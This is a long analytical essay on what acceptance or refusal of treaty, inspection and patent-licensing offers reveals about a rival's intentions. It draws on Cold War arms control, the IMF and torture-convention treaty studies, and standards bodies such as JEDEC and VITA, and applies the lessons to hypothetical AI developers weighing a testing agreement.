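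Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes his explanation that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, or he may have wanted it because he was sure they would keep theirs, as a distrustful player in a stag hunt would reason, and the archives don't settle which. Even a cautious Soviet government had reason to refuse Baruch's terms, so the refusal alone was weak evidence of racing. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They caution that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

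Stalin's cables also show his government responding to criticism of its refusal. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding special inspection bodies. Stalin approved this two days later. The change was probably not a sign of softening, because the bomb programme continued and, as the Wilson Center notes, the Soviet leaders' attention to their public position doesn't show that they wanted an agreement.

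In December the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. By the middle of 1947 even the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the drafting of the original plan, wanted the United States to leave the talks. Two years later the military analyst George Eliot proposed treating Soviet refusal of this one-sided offer as grounds for war. Under his ultimatum, the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan.

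### When inspection reveals too much

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme in 1946 could have satisfied the Americans without making the Soviets fear for their survival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, develop a general theory of this difficulty. An arms race is expensive, so both sides could gain by agreeing to avoid it. Coe and Vaynman argue that they seldom agree because inspectors who check for compliance may also find out how to attack the country they are inspecting. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are so rare, because a government could prove its compliance by admitting enough inspectors.

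In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- The monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to arm, than to keep the deal.

Some invented numbers show how these can conflict. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 10 more to the monitored state than having no deal. In any month it could spend 1 on a secret attempt to build a weapon, with a 10 percent chance of success, and the weapon would be worth 50 more than having no deal. The attempt therefore gains it 4 on average. But it loses the 10 if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. If the other side detects a failed attempt with probability *d*, the average loss is

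*10 × (0.1 + 0.9d)*

This reaches 4 when *d* is one third, so the monitoring state needs at least that chance of detecting a failed attempt. The deal needs inspections unless the monitoring state's satellites and spies can already provide that chance. Suppose that any inspection good enough to raise *d* above one quarter would reveal so much that the monitoring state would prefer to attack. Then no level of inspection can raise *d* to one third without leading to an attack. The monitored state refuses, although it would have kept a deal that was safe for it. If the weapon were worth 80 instead of 50, *d* would have to reach two thirds, which would make a deal even harder.

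Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could accept as much inspection as the other side wanted. Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object because they think the monitoring is too weak, and that governments could satisfy them with stricter monitoring if it weren't dangerous.

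The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviets rejected the inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a senior American official who said that inspecting inventories was in fact no more acceptable to the Americans. In the 1990s the United States declined to support routine inspections of biological research sites, mainly to protect its own defensive programme, although it still suspected that Russia was hiding biological weapons. A rival would have been wrong to treat this refusal as proof of an American weapons programme, since the wish to protect defensive research could also explain it.

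The United States made this kind of mistake with Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, it demanded increasingly intrusive inspections for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and American officials treated Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding them. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Most of the sites it obstructed were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam's life. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Americans largely failed to see how much danger inspections posed to Saddam, and that this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq did not fully fit the description of a cautious rival, since it planned to restart the programmes once the sanctions ended,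 but its refusals were poor evidence that it had weapons at the time.

One remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest is a third-party monitor who would have full access but report only whether the state was complying. The state would still have to trust the monitor to keep its other secrets.

### Open Skies, 1955

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The purpose was to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the offer didn't require either side to give up weapons. The Soviets refused, saying the Americans would use the flights for spying.

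Historians often describe Open Skies as an offer that Eisenhower expected the Soviets to refuse. Coe and Vaynman give good evidence that American officials commonly expected the Soviets to refuse inspections. They report that officials therefore made little effort to assess what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States. Sometimes the United States proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, confident that a Soviet refusal would give it the "moral high ground". The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* suggests that leaders on both sides behaved similarly in the 1950s and 1960s, proposing to stop making nuclear material for bombs in order to calm public fears, but never letting diplomacy override their military plans. This evidence concerns a habit of the period, however, and doesn't establish what Eisenhower himself expected in July 1955.

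Even if Eisenhower did expect the Soviets to refuse Open Skies, the proposal need not have been a joker. He could still have welcomed acceptance, because the United States stood to gain from it. Anyone could learn a good deal about American industry and bases from newspapers and maps, while the Soviet Union kept such information secret. The CIA had already concluded in 1951 that, because of this difference, the Americans would learn relatively more about general conditions on the other side from inspections than the Soviets would.

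The same difference gave the Soviets an innocent reason to refuse. According to a secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency, their main fear about inspection was military, because access to their territory might help the Americans choose targets for an attack on Soviet forces. But a Soviet government that was racing would also have wanted to hide its bases. In 1959 the Soviets accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, which posed no threat to their forces. So they didn't object to all inspection on principle, but we can't tell from this whether they would have accepted Open Skies if the flights had been less revealing.

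Later talks made more progress when the question was narrower. Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, contrasts two 1958 conferences in Geneva. The conference on preventing surprise attacks broke up after thirty fruitless sessions. At the other, scientists from both blocs considered only whether outsiders could detect nuclear tests and what a control system would need. Nogee calls that conference an unqualified success, perhaps because its task was so limited. Governments can learn from such a meeting whether verification is possible before they have to accept or refuse a commitment.

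Satellites then provided much of what Eisenhower had asked for, without Soviet permission. The United States dropped its demand for inspectors, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles themselves. In 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia, the United States and more than twenty other countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. By then Russia had a different government and far fewer secrets to lose from such flights, so its acceptance can't show which change mattered more. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

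### The zero option, 1981

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets across Europe. The United States planned to station its own medium-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel that deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their medium-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. The Soviets would have had to destroy existing weapons in return for an American promise not to deploy new ones.

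Many observers thought that the administration wanted a refusal, so that it could deploy its missiles and blame the Soviets. *Deadly Gambits*, the journalist Strobe Talbott's history of the talks, supports that view, but *Deadly Habits*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, warned that Talbott advocated an older style of arms control and was not a neutral observer. Some stronger evidence comes from the first round of talks, when the United States demanded inspections of any missile-related site, "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators later wrote that their government had believed the Americans would use such access to study Soviet weapons.

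In July 1982 the chief American and Soviet negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have let each side keep some missiles, but Washington and Moscow both rejected it. The Soviets left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the Soviet government reconsidered its reasons for refusing inspections. In the summer of 1986 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, argued that the inspections the Americans were demanding in several negotiations were harmless enough. At a Politburo meeting that August, the head of the General Staff objected to inspections of conventional forces because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the opposition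 to inspections had mostly been meant to hide weaknesses. An American who assumed that Soviet secrecy concealed strength would therefore have been largely wrong.

In early 1987 both sides made new proposals. In *First real chance of arms accord — experts*, Fillet reported for Reuters that the Americans had presented a draft treaty removing medium-range missiles from Europe and allowing each side 100 warheads elsewhere, and that it looked strikingly similar to a Soviet proposal. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which went further by eliminating the two countries' land-based missiles of this class everywhere.

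As agreement came closer, the Americans had to consider what would happen if the Soviets accepted the inspections. Soviet inspectors could then have entered American plants and might have learned about stealth aircraft and advanced radar. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections. Officials nicknamed the American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The United States now wanted inspectors only at factory gates, while Gorbachev's negotiators proposed letting them inside. Coe and Vaynman think some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, although internal Soviet papers show officials were seriously considering inspections.

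The United States therefore had to honor the central part of its 1981 offer, the elimination of the missiles, but it backed away from the inspections it had demanded. The Americans had asked for something they weren't prepared to grant, which makes the earlier Soviet refusal weaker evidence of Soviet intentions, though it doesn't prove that anyone wrote the inspection clause to provoke a refusal. American officials had argued about this danger in 1984, during talks on chemical weapons. The Defense Department wanted unimpeded access to all military sites, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed offering terms that the United States "cannot itself accept". Pell could apply the same rule by asking, before it sends its letter, whether it would sign if Rusk had written it.

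The two sides solved the inspection problem by limiting what inspectors could measure. The Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 also made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could tell the second stages apart without anyone opening the missile's container, so inspectors could check for the banned missile while learning little about the permitted one. The Soviets agreed once the Americans had reduced the risk to their secrets, which is good evidence that at least some of their earlier concern about secrecy was real.

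Other changes could also explain the acceptance. By 1987 the United States had missiles in Europe that it could offer to remove, so the exchange was much less one-sided than in 1981. The Soviet Union also had a new leader. Vaynman, in a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, argues that uncertainty caused by political change can make such agreements possible, because states that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. These changes came within six years, so by 1987 the Soviet refusal of 1981 was badly outdated evidence of Soviet intentions.

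### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large warships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including many still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited capital ships to a ratio of roughly five for the United States, five for Britain and three for Japan.

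Hughes's offer was better evidence of restraint than a general appeal for disarmament. He named the ships in public, which would have made the offer embarrassing to withdraw, and the United States was giving up a building programme that could have made its navy the strongest in the world. But the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the programme and the United States might never have finished some of the ships. It would also have kept its ships if the other countries had refused.

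At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan's delegates answered the American proposal by asking for a navy 70 percent as large as the American one. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if it had to. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held out, and Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The Americans had learned how far Japan would give way from its telegrams rather than from its public answer.

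Verification was also unusually easy because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and was hard to mistake for anything else. The British Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this is why the powers could limit capital ships without inspectors but failed to agree on armies and aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and conscription let countries expand their armies quickly, so limits on either would have needed intrusive inspections.

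Britain opposed such inspections because they would reveal how short it was of war material, a reason it could hardly give in public. The Admiralty reported in 1932 that stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried that Japan would discover the state of American defences in the Philippines.

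Britain and the United States accepted limits on battleships but resisted inspections for other weapons, which suggests that they were not simply unwilling to limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the official records for the idea that the powers chose to limit battleships because they regarded them as offensive weapons. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

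The naval limits held back construction of large warships until the mid-1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan may have accepted the limits honestly in 1922, but by 1934 that acceptance was no longer a guide to what it would do.

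## Statistics on whether joining a treaty predicts behaviour

Private papers can show why one government accepted or refused one offer, but not how often a signature predicts what a country will do next. Political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. Signatories usually behave better. The treaty may have changed their behaviour, which political scientists call constraint, or it may have screened them, meaning that the countries that signed might have behaved well anyway, or both.

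Suppose half of all AI developers sign a treaty on outside testing. Afterwards 80 percent of the signatories test their models properly, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Constraint and screening could both produce that gap:

| | Signatories before signing | Signatories after signing | Non-signatories throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure constraint | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Pure screening | 80% | 80% | 30% |

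If the treaty only constrains its members, signing makes Rusk more likely to test, but Pell learns nothing about what Rusk wants, and Rusk might stop testing if the penalties lapsed. If the treaty only screens, so that the companies that join are those that would have tested anyway, Rusk's signature is good evidence that it would test without a treaty, although the treaty has made nobody safer. A regulator would hope for constraint, but Pell can learn Rusk's intentions only from screening.

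### Treaties that require little

By the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had observed that states kept most of their treaties with little threat of punishment. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments can choose treaties they will find easy to keep. They gave the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears as few mistakes at fifteen concerts there as at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

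Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat and therefore need heavier punishment. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each answers a violation by raising its tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. A 37 percent cut needs permanent punishment, and no punishment can sustain a deeper one.

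Many well-kept treaties are shallow, meaning they require little that countries wouldn't have done anyway. The SALT II arms agreement allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals under the Montreal Protocol before they had ratified it. Downs and colleagues accept that some later arms treaties required large reductions, but the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened without those treaties. A rival that signs and keeps a shallow agreement reveals little about its intentions, because a rival with no real interest in safety could easily do the same.

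Good compliance with a deep treaty can be just as uninformative about intentions if the punishment is severe. Until 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though owners had strong reasons not to pay for the tanks, so it was not evidence that they had started to care about pollution.

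### The dispute over Article VIII

Researchers have argued for years about whether Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty constrains the countries that accept it or screens for those that would have complied anyway. A country that accepts Article VIII promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. It can break the promise but cannot withdraw it. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and does not punish countries that decline, so a country loses little by refusing.

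The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. By von Stein's count, signatories restricted these payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 percent, and non-signatories did so in 76 percent of theirs. Whatever the reason for the difference, knowing whether a country had signed helped predict whether it would restrict payments.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used a regression to try to separate the treaty's effect from that of other measured conditions, such as economic growth and swings in trade prices. For countries alike in those conditions, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87 percent without a signature and 69 percent with one. The gap peaked at 27 percentage points two years after a country had last imposed restrictions and disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons argued that signing constrains governments, because one that breaks a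 public legal promise loses its reputation with investors.

A regression can control only for measured variables. If a government privately comes to favour open markets, it will be more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, and in the regression the difference will look like an effect of the treaty. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, therefore looked at what countries did before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. With economic conditions held equal, countries about to sign were indistinguishable from countries that already had. This resembles the screening row of the table above.

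Von Stein then used a selection model, which estimates together which countries sign and which impose restrictions. A country that signs when its measured circumstances make that unlikely presumably has some hidden reason. If such countries also restrict payments less than their circumstances predict, the model treats the hidden reason as affecting both choices and removes its influence from the treaty's apparent effect. The treaty's estimated effect was then 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing afterwards.

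Von Stein interprets the work a country had to do before joining as the screen. The IMF usually urged members to remove their restrictions first and pressed them to sign only once they had. This kept out countries unlikely to comply, but it couldn't make every willing country sign. The statistical evidence of hidden motives was strong for signatories and weak for non-signatories, so signing revealed more about a country than not signing did.

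Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select which governments sign and restrain them afterwards. If breaking a promise harms a government, only governments that expect to keep it should sign, and the prospect of that harm will still restrain them when circumstances change. They added that countries may reform early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty causes part of the improvement before signature.

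They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. It included a variable that equalled one only for countries that had already signed, so the variable revealed the outcome the model was supposed to estimate. When they reran the model assuming that hidden motives played no part, the estimated effect rose by only about four points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

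Their own analysis matched each country that signed with a six-year period in which another country, or the same one at an earlier date, had the same record of restrictions and similar economic conditions but did not sign. They also matched on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. The estimated effect of signing was a 24-point reduction in the chance of restrictions the following year, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points.

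Matching has two weaknesses here. First, two governments can look alike on every measure and still want different things, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Second, only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatures they could study had a close enough match. Among the matched signatories, restrictions had barely fallen before signature, from about 71 to 66 percent. This suggests that matching left out many of the countries that had already reformed, whose behaviour screening would best explain. The two sides may therefore have been measuring different groups of countries.

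Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data using a selection model that makes weaker assumptions about how hidden motives are distributed. They concluded that both sides were partly right. They estimated that signing reduced signatories' chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points on average, with the effect lasting about ten years, and would have reduced non-signatories' chance by 10.5 points. They took that difference as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more.

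Braumoeller and colleagues disagree with von Stein about the hidden motives, however. In von Stein's results, the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. Braumoeller and colleagues found that among signatories these factors made restrictions more likely, and suggest that changes of government may have weakened these countries' enthusiasm after signing. The evidence that signatories behaved better is strong, but conclusions about what they privately wanted depend on the statistical model.

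Much of the screening was also visible in advance, since anyone following a country's restrictions could have seen them fall before the country signed. If Rusk has been using outside testers for two years, its signature on a testing agreement may add little to what Pell knows.

### When a signature is a bad sign

When an authoritarian regime signs the UN Convention Against Torture, which opened for signature in 1984, this may be a sign that it tortures more than regimes that don't sign. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) covers 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, of which 74 never joined. Before signing, the regimes that eventually signed were about 15 percentage points more likely than those that never signed to receive the worst score on a three-point torture scale, given for 50 or more reported cases. The difference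 is of borderline statistical significance, and torture is hard to measure.

Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that signing shows domestic opponents how far a ruler will go to keep power. The convention obliges its members to prosecute or extradite torturers found on their territory. This can make exile dangerous for a deposed dictator, though it hardly threatens a sitting one. Britain's highest court, for example, ruled that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, could be extradited to Spain for offences committed after Britain had ratified the convention.

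A ruler who is confident of staying in power expects to escape that penalty. Suppose signing means a loss of 10 for any ruler who later falls, and that discouraging the opposition is worth 2:

| | Chance of falling | Expected loss from signing | Gain from signing | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless ruler | 10% | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Less determined ruler | 40% | 4 | 2 | No |

Only the ruler who is more likely to torture signs the treaty. Both rulers would sign if the penalty were below 5, and neither would if it were above 20.

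If this is right, regimes that sign should last longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff's estimates imply that signatories faced roughly half the risk of losing power at any given time. They caution that this doesn't show that signing kept anyone in office, since the most determined rulers would have lasted longer anyway. They also found suggestive evidence that opposition activity and torture declined after governments signed.

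Researchers disagree about why dictatorships that torture more are also more likely to sign. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued that signing has almost no consequences for dictators because no independent court will hold them to it, but that doesn't explain why so many stayed out. The political scientist James Vreeland argued that dictatorships with opposition parties torture more, because there are more dissidents to punish, and also sign more, because the parties demand it. In his analysis, the link between torture and signing is no longer statistically significant after controlling for opposition parties and other factors. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that the estimated link hardly shrinks and only becomes less certain.

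Powell and Staton's *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* treats joining and complying as a single decision, since a government may join a treaty already intending to violate it. By their figures, which Hollyer and Rosendorff cite, 83 percent of signatories broke some provision of the convention in an average year, and 42 percent did so systematically.

Pell should therefore check who would actually face a penalty before assuming that it would deter signing. If Rusk would face a fine or a lawsuit only after losing the race, the threat would deter it least when it expects to win. A racing developer that is sure of its lead might then sign more readily than a cautious one that is unsure of its own.

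### Refusals without reasons and offers never made

These datasets record whether and when a country joined, but rarely why it stayed out, so countries with different reasons all appear as non-signatories. The IMF set no deadline for accepting Article VIII, and Simmons estimates that a new member had about a 25 percent chance of doing so within five years and a 50 percent chance within 31 years. Some countries may have wanted to keep their restrictions, while others may have been waiting for their neighbours, since a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a region that had signed made a country about 31 percent more likely to sign at any given time. The IMF also tended to advise countries with payment difficulties to wait.

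Pell can't use the treaty data to estimate how often cautious rivals refuse, because the data don't separate innocent refusals from other kinds, or a considered refusal from years without a response.

The data also leave out treaties that nobody proposed. Downs and colleagues point out that states rarely put much effort into negotiating agreements that they expect members to keep violating. If a government drops an idea because it expects a refusal, or withdraws it after a private conversation, no dataset of signatures will include it. The treaties in the data probably have terms that most prospective members could accept, so they are a poor guide to how a rival would answer a more demanding offer.

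## Licensing commitments in technical standards bodies

In a technical standards body, engineers from competing companies agree on a common design, such as Wi-Fi, so that different makers' products work together. Most of these standards are voluntary, but once a design has spread, a company that wants to sell compatible products has little choice but to use it. Many standards bodies ask companies for a written promise about their patents, and some publish the answers. Their records are therefore often better than treaty records, which rarely show why a country stayed out.

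Contreras (2011), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Ex Ante Licensing Disclosure Policies*, explains that engineers who are still writing a standard can compare several ways of doing the same job, so a patent owner who asks too much may lose to an alternative. Once manufacturers have built products around the standard, switching is expensive and the owner can demand far more, which economists call patent hold-up. To prevent it, many standards bodies ask members to disclose essential patents, meaning those that any product following the standard would infringe. Many also ask owners to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms.

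The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards, collects these promises in letters of assurance. IEEE SA's *Draft IEEE-SA Patent Policy FAQs* (2014), from the institute's standards arm, describes how a request begins:

1. Someone tells the chair of a working group that a proposed standard may need a particular company's patent.
2. The chair asks the company for a letter.
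3. The company promises free licences, licences at a reasonable rate or not to enforce the patent, or it declines to promise any of these. Engineers call the last answer a negative letter.
4. The IEEE publishes the letters it accepts.

### When a request reveals an owner's plans

The request can act as a screen, because an owner that plans to charge heavily has most to lose by promising now. Suppose one owner plans to charge $1 per device and another plans to charge $5. If either refuses to promise anything, there is a 30 percent chance that the engineers will choose a different technology. On average, then, refusing brings in $0.70 or $3.50 per device. What an owner collects by signing depends on the promise:

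| Promise | Owner planning to charge $1 | Owner planning to charge $5 |
|---|---|---|
| A "reasonable" fee, left undefined | Collects $1, so signs | Collects $4 after some legal disputes, so signs |
| A fee of at most $1 | Collects $1, so signs | Collects $1, so refuses |
| A fee of at most $1, with weaker rights against users who don't pay | Collects $0.50, so refuses | Collects $0.50, so refuses |

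Only the plain price limit separates the two owners, and FRAND promises are closer to the first row. Contreras lists five disputes between 2007 and 2010 over whether an owner's terms were FRAND, and notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure "reasonable". Even the price limit stops separating the owners if the engineers can easily do without the patent. If the chance of losing the business rose above 80 percent, the owner planning to charge $5 would expect less than $1 from refusing, and would sign too.

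### Rambus and JEDEC

Rambus designs computer memory and licenses its patents to chip makers. It applied for a broad patent in April 1990 and joined JEDEC, the body that writes standards for memory chips, in February 1992. JEDEC would not include a patented technology in a standard unless the owner promised to license it on reasonable terms. From October 1993, its manual also required participants to tell the meeting about any patents or pending patents that might be involved in the work.

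The US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), later reconstructed Rambus's conduct, partly from the company's internal emails. According to the FTC's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Rambus voted on two technologies without revealing that it was trying to patent them, although the ballot asked about relevant patents, and it twice evaded direct questions. Meanwhile, it used what it learned at the meetings to amend its patent applications to cover the standards, and the amended claims kept the 1990 date. In 1995 its representative advised colleagues that "it makes no sense to alert them" to a problem JEDEC could easily work around.

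Rambus's lawyers had warned that taking part in JEDEC could make its patents harder to enforce. Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting in December 1995 and resigned by letter in June 1996, writing that its licensing terms "may not be consistent with the terms set by standards bodies". The attached list of its patents left out the only one that Rambus believed covered JEDEC's work. JEDEC later adopted a second standard, which contained four technologies that Rambus claimed. From 1999, Rambus told manufacturers that they were infringing its patents. About 90 percent of memory chips of this kind followed the two standards.

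Rambus's resignation letter was a fairly plain refusal, and the committee received it nearly two years before approving the second standard. Members could have asked which patents Rambus had in mind, but the misleading list gave them little reason to worry. They could infer even less from Rambus's earlier silence, because most other members were silent too. After an October 1995 survey about future features, only the company presenting the results disclosed a patent interest at the next meeting.

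An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case in 2004. The commissioners voted 5–0 to reverse that decision in 2006, and in 2007 they limited Rambus's royalties on the two standards to 0.25 and 0.5 percent for three years, and to zero after that. The D.C. Circuit set the order aside in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008). The FTC had concluded that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or obtained a promise of reasonable fees, but it couldn't say which. The judges were willing to assume that losing the other technologies would have harmed competition. They held that losing the promise would not, because a company with a lawful monopoly doesn't exclude competitors by using deception to charge more.

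The judges also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. Five former participants testified that members had to disclose even planned amendments to their patent applications, but another disagreed, and the written rule didn't mention such plans. Both sides accepted that Rambus held no essential patent when it attended its last meeting. An earlier court had found "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's policy.

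The court's decision about competition law doesn't weaken the emails as evidence that Rambus meant to collect royalties on JEDEC's standards, but it shows that silence is hard to interpret when people disagree about what they had to disclose. If Pell asks Rusk to report "relevant safety problems" and hears nothing, Rusk may be hiding a problem or may think that an unfinished test doesn't count.

### VITA's price limits

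VITA is a trade association whose standards cover computer boards for demanding settings such as military equipment and aircraft. In the mid-1990s it twice had members disclose essential patents late in the process and then demand far higher royalties than anyone had expected. In 2006 it drafted a rule that was much stricter than a FRAND promise:

- Companies in a working group have to disclose their essential patents, the highest royalty they would charge and certain other restrictions.
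- They can later make these terms more generous, but not stricter.
- A company that fails to disclose its terms has to license the patent free of charge.
- Members may not negotiate royalties as a group.

The third provision penalized members for staying silent. Fear of breaking competition law is a common innocent reason for refusing, so VITA also asked the US Department of Justice to review the draft before members voted. In October 2006 the department concluded that the rule would promote competition. Pell could likewise get a regulator's opinion on its testing agreement before sending the agreement to Rusk.

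VITA's members approved the rule in January 2007 by 35 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Motorola, which had helped create VITA's original standard, voted against the rule and left VITA. It then tried to stop the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies, from re-accrediting VITA. Motorola argued that the rule would discourage companies from taking part and so lower the quality of standards. ANSI approved the rule with minor changes, and Motorola lost two appeals.

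Contreras compared critics' predictions about such rules with what happened at VITA:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Members will leave | 16 left in 2007, compared with a yearly average of 14.3 from 2004 to 2010. Contreras found evidence of only one departure over the rule, Motorola's |
| Standards will take longer | Average approval time rose from 979 days in 2003–06 to 1,298 days in 2007–10, but most of the later standards had begun before the rule |
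| Fewer standards will appear | Approvals rose from 2007 to 2010, as they did elsewhere in the industry |
| Royalties will fall | No owner lowered a stated maximum, but the fees that companies actually paid are unknown |

The evidence comes from VITA, a small organisation with only seven patent disclosures in four years. Contreras surveyed VITA's participants, and 79 percent of those who answered the question thought the rule had improved its standards. The survey could not include companies that had left. Motorola's predictions were apparently wrong, but they may have been sincere. It soon sold the division that had worked with VITA, so nobody could find out what it would have charged.

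In 2010 Microsoft sued Motorola for breaking its promise to license patents on Wi-Fi and video technology on reasonable terms, and a jury found for Microsoft in 2013. The verdict makes it more plausible that Motorola disliked price limits because it wanted to charge more, but the case concerned different patents and a much vaguer promise.

Contreras's comparison with two larger standards bodies is more informative about screening. The IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic protocols, allowed patent owners to state their licensing terms but did not require them to.

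| 2007–2010 | Stating a maximum royalty | Patent disclosures | Disclosures that named a royalty above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA | Required | 7 | 6 |
| IEEE | Optional | 349 | 2 |
| IETF | Optional | 481 | 0 |

At the IETF, 283 of the disclosures offered free licences. Owners who wanted no money readily said so, but those who wanted royalties almost never named a figure unless they had to. An optional request therefore identifies the most generous owners but doesn't distinguish those planning modest fees from those planning large ones.

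Even if such a promise reveals a company's own intentions, it doesn't reveal those of a later owner of the patents, as one of the two prices at the IEEE shows. In 1994 National Semiconductor offered to license a networking technology to anyone for a flat $1,000 if the IEEE put it in the Ethernet standard. The IEEE did so, but the patents later changed hands and the new owner did not want to honour the price. It filed a letter stating a royalty only after the FTC had ruled against it in 2008.

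### Why few bodies demand a price

*Standard-Essential Patents* (Lerner and Tirole, 2015) explains why more standards bodies don't require price limits. Suppose a patented feature is worth $10 to users and a free alternative is worth $8. Before the engineers choose between them, the owner can charge at most $2, since users would otherwise prefer the alternative. Once the patented feature is in the standard, the alternative no longer works with everyone else's products, so the owner might be able to charge $5. A price limit set in advance would hold the fee at $2.

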